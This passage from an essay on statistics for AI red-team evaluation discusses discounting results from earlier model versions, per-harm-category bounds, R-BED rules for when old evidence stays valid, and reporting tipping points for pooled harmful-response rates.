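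The objection is right about estimates, so the published estimate should use the same discount whichever way the old results point. It is weaker against a one-sided rule for release, which is meant to avoid the worse mistake. But if the discount is right, L already accounts for one mistake being worse than the other, and one-sided borrowing counts that difference twice. The real justification for one-sided borrowing is that it protects against a discount that gives the old results too much weight. Developers have reason to want that protection, since archives often consist of tests that had become too easy.

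*Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) offers a less drastic option, which sets the weight on earlier results according to the increase in false claims that the analyst will accept. In the running example, a discount of 0.15 raised from 8% to 22% the chance that a model with a 10% harmful-response rate would pass. A developer who would accept at most a 15% chance would have to give the earlier results less weight.

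### One bad category among many

A low average can hide a category with a high rate. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests in each of 16 harm categories and finds no harmful responses in the 3,200 tests. The upper bound on the average rate is 0.09%. But if fifteen categories had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 1%, the average would be only 0.06%, and there would still be a 13% chance of finding no harmful responses. For any single category, 200 tests without a harmful response give an upper bound of 1.5%.

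Claiming a rate below 0.1% in each of the 16 categories takes 2,994 clean tests per category, or about 48,000 in total. Even then, each claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the categories are independent and each only just meets the standard, the probability that all 16 claims are true is 0.95^16, or 44%. To be 95% sure of all of them, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the categories, which raises the total to about 92,000 clean tests.

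Requiring zero harmful responses in every category also rejects safe models. A model with a true rate of 0.01% in every category would have less than a 1% chance of completing the 48,000 tests without a harmful response. A workable plan allows a few harmful responses in each category and runs more tests to compensate.

The number of responses per prompt matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared three responses per prompt at temperature 0 with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling exposed failures in many more risk categories, and no model had a low failure rate in every category. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that a low rate per attempt doesn't guarantee a low rate over many attempts, because the chance of harm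 varies from prompt to prompt.

If the developer borrows 2,800 old clean tests for each category and adds them to the 200 new ones, all 16 categories appear to meet the 0.1% threshold, including any whose harmful-response rate has just risen.

### Rules instead of a discount

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for deciding whether old evidence still counts. Risk-Based Evaluability Design, or R-BED, is a method for connecting test results to decisions about deploying an AI system. For each piece of evidence, the developer records which components it depends on, such as the model, the prompts or the tools, and how strongly it depends on each. When a component changes, the size of the change determines what happens to the evidence.

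| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | Still valid | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | Still valid | Still valid | Review |

"Review" means a person must confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone reruns the test, but it may support an existing authorization until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes "unresolved".

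Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 60 forced attempts, no refund above the limit went through, which gives an upper bound of 6.0% (from a two-sided interval), below the 10% threshold. This evidence remains valid after a small edit to the system prompt, but not after a major change to the model.

Red-team results depend critically on the model, so a major new version would make the 2,900 old clean tests invalid. Even after a minor update, the developer would have to rerun them before using them to support a new claim. Without the old tests, the developer would have only the 100 new ones and a bound of 2.9%.

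These rules need no estimate of drift, and a developer who sets them in advance can't adjust them to suit the results. But they discard useful information, since a round on the previous version still provides some evidence about the new one. Someone also still has to judge whether a change is minor or major. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not yet account for many small patches that add up to a large change, and that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

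*AILuminate* is stricter still. It requires publishers to label results from retired versions of the benchmark "obsolete", and it treats a tested system with a new system prompt as untested. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao object to such all-or-nothing treatment because it either wastes evidence or gives it too much weight. A developer could use R-BED's categories to decide which old results to include and a numerical discount to decide how much they count.

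### What to report

Readers can check a pooled result only if they have the numbers behind it. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found exact counts of both harmful responses and tests for only one harm measure. None of the documents described the dependence between tests.

Some results should stay unpublished until their uncertainty is known. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether disguised requests get past a model's safeguards, withholds each model's results by harm category until it can give margins of error. The benchmark had only 24 original prompts per category, which the testers transformed repeatedly, and the grader's error rate was still above target.

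A report that borrows old counts should also give the discount at which its conclusion changes, which medical statisticians call the tipping point. *NP-LEAP* (2026) describes tipping-point analyses as common in submissions to regulators and runs one at discounts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) defines the tipping point as the first value, in a preset order, at which the result meets the decision criterion.

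For the running example, with the claim that the harmful-response rate is probably below 5%, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| New round, raw counts | 36 refused, 2 partly harmful, 2 fully harmful |
| Earlier round, raw counts | 388 refused, 8 partly harmful, 4 fully harmful |
| Starting prior | One half per outcome |
| New round alone | 12.0% (4.1% to 23.4%) |
| Discount and reason | 0.15, for a typical drift of 2 points |
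| Pooled at that discount | 6.7% (2.7% to 12.3%) |
| Pooled at full weight | 3.9% (2.3% to 5.8%) |
| Conclusion | Claim not supported |
| Discount at which the conclusion changes | About 0.33 |

Using the last entry, a reader who disagrees with the chosen discount can check whether the conclusion still holds without redoing the analysis. Giving the old tests a weight of 0.2 leads to the same conclusion as the developer's, but a weight of 0.5 does not. If the claim required 95% probability instead, no discount would support it, because even full pooling leaves an 11% chance that the rate is above 5%.

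When the new data determine how much weight the old results get, the tipping point should refer to the final weight. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) does this and finds a tipping point of about 0.476 in a clinical example. The running example's tipping point is about 0.53 under the mixture prior with a uniform alternative. Its final weight was 0.59, so a slightly lower starting weight on the old results would have reversed the decision.

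Weru and colleagues describe a proposal to choose the smallest weight on earlier results that shows a benefit, provided that experts agree it reflects a reasonable degree of similarity. Red-team reports can state this tipping point so that readers can judge whether the old and new models are similar enough to justify it. In the clean-result example it is 0.998, so a reader who accepts the claim that the harmful-response rate is under 0.1% has to believe that a test of the old model provides almost exactly as much evidence as a test of the new one.
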